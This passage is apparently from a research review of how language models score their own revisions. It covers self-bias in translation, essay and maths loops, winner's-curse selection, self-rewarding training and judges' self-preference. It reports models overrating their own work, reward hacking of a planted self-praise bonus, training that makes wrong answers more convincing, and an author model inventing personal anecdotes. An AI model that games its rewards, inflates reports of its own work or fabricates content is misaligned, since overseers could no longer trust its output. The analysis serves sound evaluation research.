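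This procedure would produce a growing gap even in a model with no tendency to favour its own work. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and other answers the rest of the time. Assume for simplicity that the vote always goes to the most common answer. The first solution then agrees with the vote 50% of the time and is correct 30% of the time, so the expected Bias is 0.2. After one round, the current answer is always the common wrong one, which agrees with every later vote and is never correct, so Bias is 1.

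If the most common answer is right, the self-score and the outside score both rise to 1, so there is no gap between them. Across a set of problems, Bias rises towards the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is wrong. In practice, a less common answer will sometimes win a close vote, which spreads the rise over several rounds.

Xu and colleagues interpret the growth as a bias towards certain reasoning paths. That fits a model that repeats the same mistake, but the model never rates its own solution in this procedure. A rising gap in this version doesn't mean that the loop failed, because voting makes the result more accurate on problems where the right answer is the most common one. Huang and colleagues found that a vote over nine answers raised an OpenAI chat model's accuracy on grade-school maths from 76.7% to 88.2%.

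The self-evaluation version is therefore the better evidence about self-bias. Its results are consistent with Madaan and colleagues' experiments, in which ChatGPT approved nearly all of its own maths solutions. But with only 100 problems, each changed verdict moves Bias by 0.01, so small differences between the three models' curves probably mean little.

### Essays

Pan and colleagues started from 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One instance of a model acted as the judge and another instance of the same model as the author. In each of five rounds, the judge wrote feedback on the essay and scored it out of 10, and the author then revised it. Each round started from the newest version, even if its score had dropped. The researchers prompted the judge to suggest improvements even to a good essay, and the author to make real edits instead of copying the text.

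The rubric covers conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth of reflection, vividness of detail, and style. The judge also gave an overall score. GPT-3.5 was both author and judge in one set of runs, and GPT-4 was both in the other. Within each set, the author and the judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations and 92 runs per model.

Pan and colleagues hired 23 annotators through Upwork, a website for freelancers, to provide the outside score. All were native English speakers with a background in the humanities who had passed a trial round with essays of known quality. Three randomly chosen annotators scored each essay with the judge's rubric. No annotator saw two versions from the same run, so nobody could reward an essay for looking better than its predecessor. The two models produced 920 edited essays, which received about 2,760 ratings, compared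 with 300 in the translation check.

Pan and colleagues also had the same model score every version a second time, without access to the earlier rounds. They never passed these scores to the model acting as author.

GPT-3.5 and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. Once the editing began, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. When the same model scored the essays without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. A simple preference for its own prose doesn't explain this difference, because it should have led GPT-3.5 to overrate the edited essays whether or not it could see the earlier rounds.

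#### Two essays in detail

Pan and colleagues print one complete run for each model. The first essay is about a student who fails to get a choral speaking team to turn up for practice and learns to lead it. The second is a short piece of advice about happy thoughts. The judges scored originality as well, although the printed rubric has no such item. These are the averages of the five item scores:

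| Round | Choir essay (GPT-3.5) | Happiness essay (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

In the choir essay, the judge asked for deeper reflection on the broader meaning of the experience. The author added a closing paragraph on trust, motivation and collaboration, and the judge then praised the essay's deeper reflection. Later the judge asked for concrete details about how the student had won the team over. The author responded with general sentences about leadership and, in round 4, cut the joke that had ended the original essay. The judge gave these versions 8 or 9 points for depth, although under the rubric, reflection that stays at "superficial generalizations" earns 4 to 6.

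GPT-3.5's third revision was a word-for-word copy of the second, despite the instruction not to copy. The judge lowered its scores for detail from 9 to 7 and for depth from 9 to 8. So a score on a single item can change by a point or two even when the text is identical.

The happiness essay had no personal story, and the GPT-4 judge's feedback called for one. The author model invented a hard semester at college with a comforting quotation from Seneca, and in the next round a best friend named Lisa, a cheerful lawyer. The judge's feedback praised the personal touch in both versions, and the version with Lisa scored 10 on every item. By the last round, the opening "Everyone longs to be happy" had become a sentence about "the grand waltz of life". The invented anecdotes would matter a great deal to an admissions officer, and the rubric includes honest writing, but a judge that sees only the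 text can't detect that they were invented. Pan and colleagues don't print the annotators' scores for these two essays, so it's unclear how far the annotators disagreed with the judge about the version with Lisa.

#### Results by rubric item

For GPT-3.5, the annotators and the judge clearly agreed only on conventions, with both finding that grammar and punctuation improved throughout the five rounds. On depth, detail and style, the judge's scores kept rising, while the annotators' scores levelled off after the first round or dropped in the last few. This fits the translation results, where fluency improved but overall quality didn't.

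Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge take the same shortcuts because they are the same model. The model writes what it mistakes for depth, then makes the same mistake when scoring it. The closing paragraphs of the choir essay look like an example. However, this doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 stopped making the mistake when it scored the essays without the history.

#### The effect of shared history

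The gap between GPT-3.5's judge and the annotators was obvious when the author and the judge could see the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When one saw three and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing the same context matters more than its length. Their explanation is that, as the shared history grows, the system messages that distinguish the two roles make up a smaller part of the prompt, and the author and the judge increasingly misread the rubric in the same ways.

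The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Each combination has only 23 essays, so a real gap can easily fail to reach significance. Showing that equal history makes a difference would require comparing the gaps in the different combinations directly. The pattern is also odd. When the judge sees three rounds and the author sees one, they share the latest round, just as they do when each sees only one, yet only the second combination showed inflation. Pan and colleagues themselves call some of the trends counterintuitive. Giving the author and the judge different histories is easy to try, but it needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

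A simpler explanation for part of the inflation is that the judge has its own earlier advice in context and raises the score when the author follows it, which a new reader without that advice would have no reason to do. The judge's comments on the choir essay fit this explanation well. It would also explain why scores given without the history stayed close to the human scores, but not why unequal histories should help.

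#### GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5

GPT-4's judge also scored the essays higher than the annotators did, but the two sets of scores didn't move in opposite directions. The human scores lagged behind in the middle rounds and then started to rise. GPT-4's revisions therefore seem to have improved the essays, but by less than its judge's scores indicated. Pan and colleagues say that stronger models may be less prone to the problem and leave the question to later work. They are right to be cautious, because comparing two models can't separate the effect of size from that of their other differences.

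### Where the work improved and where only the scores did

The work improved when the critic could point to a specific fault the model knew how to fix, such as a missing word or a grammatical slip, but not when finding the fault required knowledge the model lacked, as with a misread Yoruba phrase, or a judgement about whether a reflection is deep. Later experiments that measured only outside quality are broadly consistent with this. In *RefineBench* (2025), most models' scores in science and mathematics changed by between −1.2 and +2.5 when the models refined their answers without help. *FinLFQA* (2025) reports that self-feedback made long answers to financial questions worse for every model tested.

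An error that is easy to fix can still be easy to overlook, though. Coverage of the required words improved, but the gap between estimated and real coverage still grew. Essay grammar is the only case here in which the self-scores and the outside scores rose together. One likely reason is that grammar is scored in points, so a judge can correctly add one for a small improvement, whereas a single missing word makes a text fail on coverage, so a critic that overlooks it gets the whole score wrong.

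An outside score may also miss what a revision does to other aspects of the text. *GIER* (2025) tested a self-refinement method over five rounds. In one task, a model had to pick out the sentences in privacy policies that answer a question. In every round it found more of the relevant sentences but also picked more irrelevant ones, so a score that counted only the relevant sentences would have shown steady progress. When the task was checking scientific claims, the model found more of the supporting evidence for three rounds, but the accuracy of its verdicts never changed.

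The loop can also fail for reasons other than overrating. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of self-correction. On grade-school maths, the same model lost less than one percentage point. The researchers suggest that the wrong multiple-choice options often look relevant, so a request to reconsider pushes the model towards one of them.

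Nobody can rank the tasks by how much self-bias they produce, because the experiments differ in too many ways at once:

| Task | When a revision replaces the draft | Does the critic see earlier rounds? | Self-score | Outside score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | If its self-score is higher | No | −25 to 0 | BLEURT and one student |
| Word coverage | If its self-score is higher | No | Pass or fail | Exact word match |
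| Mathematics (voting version) | If the vote disagrees with the draft | No | Agrees or not | Correct final answer |
| Essays | Always | One or three rounds | Up to 10 | Three annotators per essay |

GPT-4's gap of 14.6 points in translation can't be converted to a pass/fail scale or a ten-point one. The critics' prompts also differ. When Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the review prompt on Llama 2 70B, its accuracy on grade-school maths after two rounds was 36.5%, 30.5% or 41.5%, depending on the version. A modest difference between two tasks may therefore come from the prompts.

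The differences in design help narrow down the causes. The essay loop kept every revision, so its inflated scores can't be due to a rule that selects the highest-scored draft. In translation, the critic saw only the source and the current draft, so that gap can't be due to the critic reading its own earlier advice. So at least one cause must differ between the two tasks, unless both gaps come from something more basic, such as errors the model can't detect.

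Neither study had its critic score the same unchanged draft repeatedly, which would have shown how much the scores rise without any revision. The closest case is GPT-3.5's accidental copy of the choir essay, which received a lower score than the original.

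## How keeping the highest-scored draft inflates the score

In the translation and word-coverage experiments, a revision replaced the current draft only if its self-score was higher. This rule can raise self-bias even if the model scores its tenth revision as leniently as its first draft. Every score contains some error, and a draft whose score is too high is more likely to be kept than an equally good one whose score is too low. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the item most.

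### Selection with a constant bias

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. The self-score of draft $t$ is

$$s_t = q_t + b + e_t$$

where $q_t$ is the draft's true quality, $b$ is a constant bias and $e_t$ is noise, meaning error that varies from one draft to the next. The noise averages zero and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Suppose that all drafts are equally good. After ten rounds, the model has scored 11 drafts and the rule has kept the one with the highest score. Quality and bias are the same for all 11, so that draft has the most favourable noise. On average, the largest of 11 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. The first draft was not selected for its score, so its noise averages zero, and self-bias grows by $1.59\sigma$ over the ten rounds.

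With noise of 4 points on the 25-point translation scale, selection would inflate the score by about 6.3 points, close to the 6.4-point rise in GPT-4's scores for its Yoruba translations. Noise of that size is plausible, because a critic that misses one major error changes the score by five points. But nobody has measured the noise in GPT-4's scores, so the match doesn't show that selection caused the rise.

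The constant bias $b$ does not affect the growth because it does not change the ranking of the drafts, as Wahi notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026).

If the drafts differ in quality, the rule also selects for real improvement. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of quality across drafts. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and quality and noise contribute to the kept draft's advantage in proportion to their variances:

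$$\text{Gain in quality} = m\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}} \qquad \text{Growth in bias} = m\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

$m$ is the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per draft, which is 1.59 for 11 drafts. If quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and scoring noise has one of 4, the scores have a standard deviation of 5, and the kept score rises by about 8 points in ten rounds. Quality accounts for 9/25 of the variance, so about 2.9 of those points are real improvement and 5.1 are bias.

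| Round | Growth in bias if all drafts are equally good | Gain in quality (spread 3, noise 4) | Growth in bias (spread 3, noise 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56σ | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.85σ | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.27σ | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.59σ | 2.9 | 5.1 |

In this example, keeping the highest-scored draft does lead to better drafts, but the improvement in the self-score is almost three times the real improvement.

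About four fifths of the growth comes in the first five rounds, so a gap that opens quickly and then levels off is consistent with selection. Selection alone doesn't explain a gap that widens steeply later, like GPT-3.5's in the word-coverage task.

### The same effect without a lenient judge

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in loops where leniency could not affect the scores. Alibaba's Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for a task, such as classifying questions or solving maths problems. In each generation, a model proposed four new versions. A program checked the answers that each version produced on a small, fixed set of questions, and the best version replaced the current one if it scored higher. The small number of questions made the scores noisy, because a version can do well on 16 questions by luck.

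Hu and Tang estimated real accuracy on 600 other questions. The final score exceeded real accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In classifying bank customers' queries, the score on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points. This looks very much like the translation results, although no model had graded anything.

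Their version of the selection formula predicted that, with 16 questions, changes accepted in the first generation would be overstated by an average of 9.0 points, and they measured 9.1. The agreement holds only on average, and on two of the tasks the prediction was off by four to six points.

### Where the assumptions fail

Self-scores in translation can't rise above 0, so the inflation stops once the critic lists no errors. Because of this cap, it's more useful to calculate how often a flawed draft gets a perfect score at least once. Suppose that the critic misses every error in a flawed draft 20% of the time, independently for each revision, and that no revision fixes the flaws. The probability of at least one perfect score among 11 drafts is $1 - 0.8^{11}$, or 91%. Keeping the highest-scored draft would therefore raise the share of items with a perfect self-score from 20% to 91%, with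 no change in the critic or the quality of the translations.

A cap also hides differences between drafts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the top score, the choice among them is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. The keep-if-higher rule would keep whichever came first.

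The drafts in a loop are not independent either, because a revision usually keeps much of the earlier text. If the critic misses the same mistake in every version, the scoring error raises all the scores equally and can't affect which draft scores highest. If the scoring errors of any two drafts have a correlation of 0.75, bias grows by $0.79\sigma$, half as much as it would with independent errors. In Hu and Tang's runs, the noise specific to each candidate made up 44 to 60% of the noise variance in a measured gain.

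The model also assumes that revisions are as good as first drafts on average. Hu and Tang found that the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but that only 4 to 39% of later rewrites were better than the version they would have replaced. If a revision is worse than the current draft by one standard deviation of the noise in their measured difference, the rule accepts it only about 16% of the time. In those cases, noise favors the revision by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the score appears to rise by about half a standard deviation while quality falls by one.

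Some scoring errors are random, so a language model can give the same text different scores on different runs. Others repeat every time. For example, the critic may miss a mistranslation on every run because the wording is fluent. Selection inflates the kept score by the same amount in both cases, but random errors lead the loop to keep an ordinary draft that happened to score high, while repeating errors lead it to keep a draft whose faults the critic can't detect.

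### Choosing the best of up to 32 translations

An experiment by Xu and colleagues comes close to isolating selection. DeepSeek-MoE, Mixtral and LLaMA-2 7B each generated $k$ translations of every Yoruba sentence, scored them with the usual critic's prompt and kept the one with the highest score. The models revised nothing and saw no earlier criticism. The kept translations had the following Bias:

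| Translations per sentence ($k$) | LLaMA-2 7B | Mixtral | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| 16 | 20.7 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| 32 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 18.5 |

Each model used the same critic's prompt throughout, so choosing from more candidates is enough to explain the growth. Ten rounds of refinement produce 11 drafts, and LLaMA-2's Bias had already more than doubled with eight candidates. Xu and colleagues attribute the growth to amplification of an already biased self-evaluation, but a constant bias could not cause it. The growth must come from errors that differ between candidates, which would inflate the kept score even if they averaged zero.

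The figures fit the simple model only loosely. The expected maximum is 1.42 standard deviations for 8 draws and 2.07 for 32, so LLaMA-2's Bias, which rose by about 11 points up to $k=8$, should have risen by about 5 more by $k=32$. It rose by only 1.1, probably because most of the translations it kept already had perfect scores.

Mixtral's dip at $k=4$ is harder to explain, because the model predicts growth at every step. Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but if the scoring errors had a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two separate samples of 100 sentences would have a standard error of about 1.1. A chance dip of 2.3 points would be possible but not very likely.

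Xu and colleagues also don't report the self-scores and outside scores behind these figures, so it's unclear whether the kept translations were any better than a single sample. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports both kinds of score for programming. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 problems and then judged them. For a single solution, its approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. For the solution it preferred out of 16, the difference was 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

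### When the selected samples become training data

In self-rewarding training, a model generates several responses to each prompt, scores them itself and learns from the highest-scoring ones. The retrained model then produces the next batch. Xu and colleagues presented their experiment as a warning about this method, but they didn't train a model on the selected translations, so their results cover only the selection step.

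Training on the selected samples should amplify consistent scoring errors much more than random ones. If the model consistently overrates a certain kind of text, the selected samples will contain too much of it, and the model will learn to write more of it. Random errors are unrelated to the text, so the model can't learn a pattern from them. In self-refinement the inflation is limited to a single draft, but after training it affects everything the model writes.

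Zhou tested this on grade-school maths with Qwen3-4B. The model approved or rejected its own answers without seeing the solutions, and training made it favour answers like the approved ones. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou also had the untrained model judge the answers, and its approval of wrong ones rose from 65% to 89%. The wrong answers had become more convincing, so a more lenient judge can't be the whole explanation. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between approval rate and accuracy did not grow.

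These numbers are close to a worst case, since Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, the models started at 76 to 88% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. Approval rose in only three of five training runs when Google's Gemma 3 was used instead of Qwen3.

Other recent results suggest that self-rewarding can go wrong, though not always immediately. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations improved at first, but much later its accuracy dropped sharply while its reward kept rising. Supplying the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports limited gains when the model acts as its own judge, and suggests that a bias towards longer responses may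 account for some of the apparent improvement.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known error in the reward by giving a bonus to responses with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. A separate, larger model judged the responses. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. On a test of medical questions, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. In the other two settings, the model never learned to exploit the bonus, perhaps because the rewarded feature was too rare in its responses. This explanation is plausible because selection can only amplify an error that some of the samples already benefit from.

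*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) presents a more optimistic result, with theoretical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. Its reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own response, not a grade that the model gives when asked to judge, so the guarantees offer little reassurance when a judge overlooks errors.

Zhou found a reward that resisted inflation. A judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and approved only answers that matched its own. It approved none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy didn't improve. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and answers that a program can match exactly, so it would not work for essays or translations.

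### Testing a loop for selection effects

Anyone running a loop can check how much of a rising self-score comes from selection. Each check looks at whether the rise from first drafts to later drafts survives a change in the procedure:

| Check | If the rise disappears | If the rise remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore the first and kept drafts with the same model | The kept drafts had lucky scores | The drafts are better, or the model overrates them every time |
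| Rescore the first and kept drafts with another model | The first model probably overrated the kept drafts | The drafts are better, or both models make the same errors |
| Run the loop again and accept every revision | The keep-if-higher rule caused the rise | The revisions are better, or the critic overrates them more than the first drafts |

In the example with a quality spread of 3 and noise of 4, the kept score rises by about 8 points. If all the noise is random, a new score for the kept draft will average only 2.9 points above the first draft's. If half of the noise variance comes from errors that repeat on the same text, the difference will average 5.4 points. Only the new scores should count, because taking the higher of the old and new scores would select for high scores again.

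One new score per draft is often enough, because averaging over 100 drafts reduces random noise of 4 points to a standard error of 0.4. Small samples are less reliable. Hu and Tang rescored their first and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the bias on average, but the typical error of a single estimate was still 5.7 points, down from 15.5.

The critic needs the same prompt as in the loop, including any history, because removing the history could itself lower the scores. The scoring also has to involve some randomness. At a temperature of 0, where a model chooses its most likely output, rescoring will mostly return the old scores. In *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an untrained model solved 200 maths problems twice at this setting, and 8% of its results switched between right and wrong. This fell to 2% when the problems were sent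 one at a time instead of 64 at once. That is too little variation for a useful test, so it's better to rescore both sets of drafts at a higher temperature.

A second model may be stricter, so the comparison should use the change in score from first to kept drafts rather than the scores themselves. Even if the second model's scores don't rise, this doesn't prove that the first model favours its own writing, because the two models may overlook different errors. Agreement between them doesn't prove quality either. In Zhou's maths experiment, training on Qwen's verdicts also raised the share of wrong answers that other companies' models approved, from 48% to 57% for Meta's Llama and from 76% to 92% for Google's Gemma.

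Accepting every revision, as the essay experiment did, removes selection, so any remaining rise in the newest drafts' scores must have another cause. The comparison is imperfect because the loop then also revises bad drafts that the rule would have rejected.

One version of this check needs no new run, because the original loop has already scored every revision, including the rejected ones. If the average score of all proposed revisions stays flat while the kept score rises, selection is the likely cause. If the proposals' scores rise too, the revisions may be improving, the critic may be overrating them more, or they may contain overrated passages carried over from the drafts that the rule kept. Xu and colleagues don't report scores for the rejected revisions, so we don't know how much of the growth in their translation experiment came from selection.

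## Testing whether a model favours its own text

The keep-if-higher rule exploits scoring errors the critic already makes, but doesn't explain their source. A critic might overrate a draft because the same model wrote it, or because the critic can't detect its flaws. The self-bias measure compares two scores for the same text, so it can't distinguish these causes. Distinguishing them requires having the critic score text by other authors too.

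### Rewriting another system's translations

In one experiment of this kind, Xu and colleagues used Madlad400-10b, a multilingual translation system, to translate 100 Yoruba sentences into English. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each scored these translations, rewrote them in their own style without trying to improve them, and scored the rewritten versions. BLEURT again provided the outside scores.

GPT-4 and Gemini underrated Madlad's translations. After the translations were rewritten, the bias of all three models rose. The rise can't have come from keeping only the rewrites that scored higher, because every rewrite was included. The rewriting wasn't guided by criticism either. Xu and colleagues concluded that models favour text that follows their own style.

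The rise in measured self-bias is weaker evidence of favouritism than it seems. Xu and colleagues themselves attribute the rise mainly to a fall in quality, which the models mistook for an improvement. Part of that fall may not be real, because BLEURT can penalise harmless rewording.

The initial underrating could also arise without favouritism. Suppose that a critic ignores authorship, notices half of the error points in any translation and deducts another 2 points for faults that aren't there. It would deduct 10 points from a draft with 16 points of errors, overrating it by 6, and 3 points from a draft with 2 points of errors, underrating it by 1. If Madlad translated Yoruba much better than GPT-4 did, such a critic would underrate Madlad's translations and overrate GPT-4's first drafts.

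This invented critic doesn't fully explain the real models' behaviour. If rewriting raised a draft's errors from 2 points to 8, the critic would overrate the new version by 2 points, but the score it gave would still fall from −3 to −6. The real models rated the rewritten translations as improvements, so the new wording must have made them miss some errors or raised the score in some other way.

Smoother wording could do both, and the Yoruba translations did become more fluent over the rounds while their quality did not change. Xu and colleagues measured the gain in fluency with UniEval, a trained metric, and report no separate human check of it. If the gain is real, a critic might miss a mistranslation because the sentence around it reads well. But the critic might also miss the same mistranslation in an equally fluent sentence by another model.

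The experiment produced three sets of 100 rewritten translations, one per model, but each model scored only its own set. With little extra work, GPT-4 could also have scored Gemini's and GPT-3.5's versions, which would have shown whether it rewarded its own style or any fluent rewriting.

### Self-recognition, familiarity and shared blind spots

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those written by people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. They then trained versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better or worse, and found that self-preference increased linearly with recognition. They acknowledged that this correlation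 doesn't prove recognition causes the preference.

The models were much worse at recognising their own summaries when they saw one at a time. This matters for refinement because the critic in a translation loop also sees one text at a time. In that setting, only GPT-4 still did noticeably better than chance, and it very rarely called any summaries its own, even those it had written.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argued for familiarity instead. They measured it by perplexity, which says how improbable a model finds a text. If the model assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to the text's $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), then

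$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Models tend to assign high probability to their own output, so it usually has low perplexity for them.

Wataoka and colleagues had models judge pairs of chatbot replies that people had already voted on. Four of the six open models they tested favoured the low-perplexity reply more strongly than people did. When the replies in a pair had similar perplexities, it made little difference for these four whether the judge had written the reply. They couldn't run this test on GPT-4, which had shown the strongest self-preference, because they had no access to its perplexities.

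A model can overrate its own text because of blind spots, such as a phrase it misreads both when writing and when judging, even if it neither recognises the text as its own nor finds it familiar. Blind spots easily explain why self-scores are too high, but they don't explain on their own why the gap grows.

In the first drafts of GPT-4's Yoruba translations, the human rater deducted 15 points on average and GPT-4 deducted about 7, a gap of 8. After revision, GPT-4's deduction fell almost to zero while the human one stayed at 15, so the gap widened to almost 15. If the revisions had fixed 7 points' worth of real errors, the human deduction would also have fallen, to about 8, and the gap would have stayed the same. The revisions therefore either replaced errors that GPT-4 detected with errors that it missed, or changed text that GPT-4 had wrongly marked as an error.

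The three causes predict different things over successive rounds:

| Cause | The judge's own drafts | Equally good drafts by another model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Inflation from round 0, which grows only if the drafts become easier to recognise | No inflation from this cause |
| Familiarity | Inflation grows as revisions move towards wording the model finds likely, then levels off | The same inflation if the wording is equally familiar |
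| Shared blind spots | Inflation grows if revisions swap visible errors for invisible ones | The same inflation if the drafts contain the same kinds of errors |

Self-recognition explains the growth of self-bias in translation least well, because GPT-4 had written every draft from round 0 onwards and its critic saw only one draft at a time. Familiarity and blind spots both fit, and they can work together, since mistakes are easier to miss in natural-sounding English.

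### Comparing a judge's own mistakes with other models' mistakes

Much of the evidence for self-preference comes from cases in which a judge wrongly chooses its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other reply. This gap may overstate GPT-4's self-preference, because people preferred its reply in 88% of these pairs, and the rest were probably closer contests, which any judge would find harder.

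Roytburg and colleagues deal with this problem by using other models' wrong answers as a baseline. For a question that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right, they record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and repeat the vote. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that other language models judged the answer worse than the reference.

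The same judge can look biased on one task and fair on another:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for other models' worse answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH-500 (competition maths) | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | German–English translation | 23.3% | 15.2% | +8.1 |
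| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

In mathematics, self-preference remained statistically significant for only two of 11 judges. It also shrank on MMLU but remained significant for seven of 11. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that models may learn a persuasive style in training that sways their own votes. In programming, seven of 11 judges also kept a significant preference, though it was smaller, at between 1 and 10 percentage points.

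Roytburg and colleagues' results for summaries fit poorly with the self-recognition account, because they come from the same task that Panickssery and colleagues used. With the baseline, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own worse summaries than other models' worse summaries. Each comparison used only 59 to 173 summaries, and another model, GPT-5, judged which were worse.

Translation matters most here because it gave Xu and colleagues their largest body of evidence for growing self-bias. All three judges still had a significant preference for their own translations, but of only 3 to 8 points, compared with 23 to 42 without the baseline. German is also a much easier source language for these models than Yoruba.

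The baseline matches answers by outcome, so two wrong answers count as equal even if one is far more convincing. This could exaggerate favouritism, because a model may detect another model's mistakes more easily than its own, which it has already failed to detect once. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's, and separately using only models of similar overall accuracy. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

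In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of answers of about equal quality, whether both were good or both were bad. Two other models scored the answers from 0 to 10, and a pair qualified if the scores differed by at most 0.25. Of 20 judges, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

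Their baseline is the rate at which the judge picks a designated answer when other models wrote both. Each answer in a pair takes a turn as the designated one, so this rate is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. The baseline corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but not for the judge's general preferences. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers will seem to favour itself, even if it would have liked another model's long answer just as much.

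### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that favouritism persists even when the criteria leave no room for taste. Twelve models judged whether outputs met single requirements, such as containing no commas or passing a given software test, and a program determined the correct answers. The researchers measured how often each judge passed outputs on requirements they had failed. They divided this rate for the judge's own outputs by its average rate for unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

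For simple instructions like the one about commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above 1, at 1.08 and 1.30. In programming, eight were significantly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, at 20, although it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A ratio between two small error rates can be very large even when few verdicts are wrong.

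Pombal and colleagues considered whether strong models simply make mistakes that are harder to spot. They grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest one. GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, had an overall ratio of 6, but its ratio fell to between 1 and 2 in the two hardest groups and was no longer significantly above 1.

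This control accounts for difficulty that all the judges share, but not for a blind spot specific to one model. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem and writes the wrong program, it may well misread the problem again as a judge and pass the program. It doesn't have this problem when judging another model's mistake. A blind spot would produce a high ratio without any favouritism. It would also explain why the bias was so much smaller for instructions such as avoiding commas, which take little understanding to check.

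Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference correlated more strongly with a model's ability to recognise its own output, and with output length, than with perplexity. This is evidence against familiarity as the main cause, at least on these tasks. They also found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two outputs than when they assessed one at a time. Most refinement critics score a single draft, so figures from head-to-head comparisons probably overstate self-preference in a refinement loop.

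### Authorship and authorship labels

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the actual source of a piece of work from the source the judge was given. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the ingredients were already worded, the selections contained none of the models' own prose. They still reflected each model's habits enough for a simple classifier to identify the source about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

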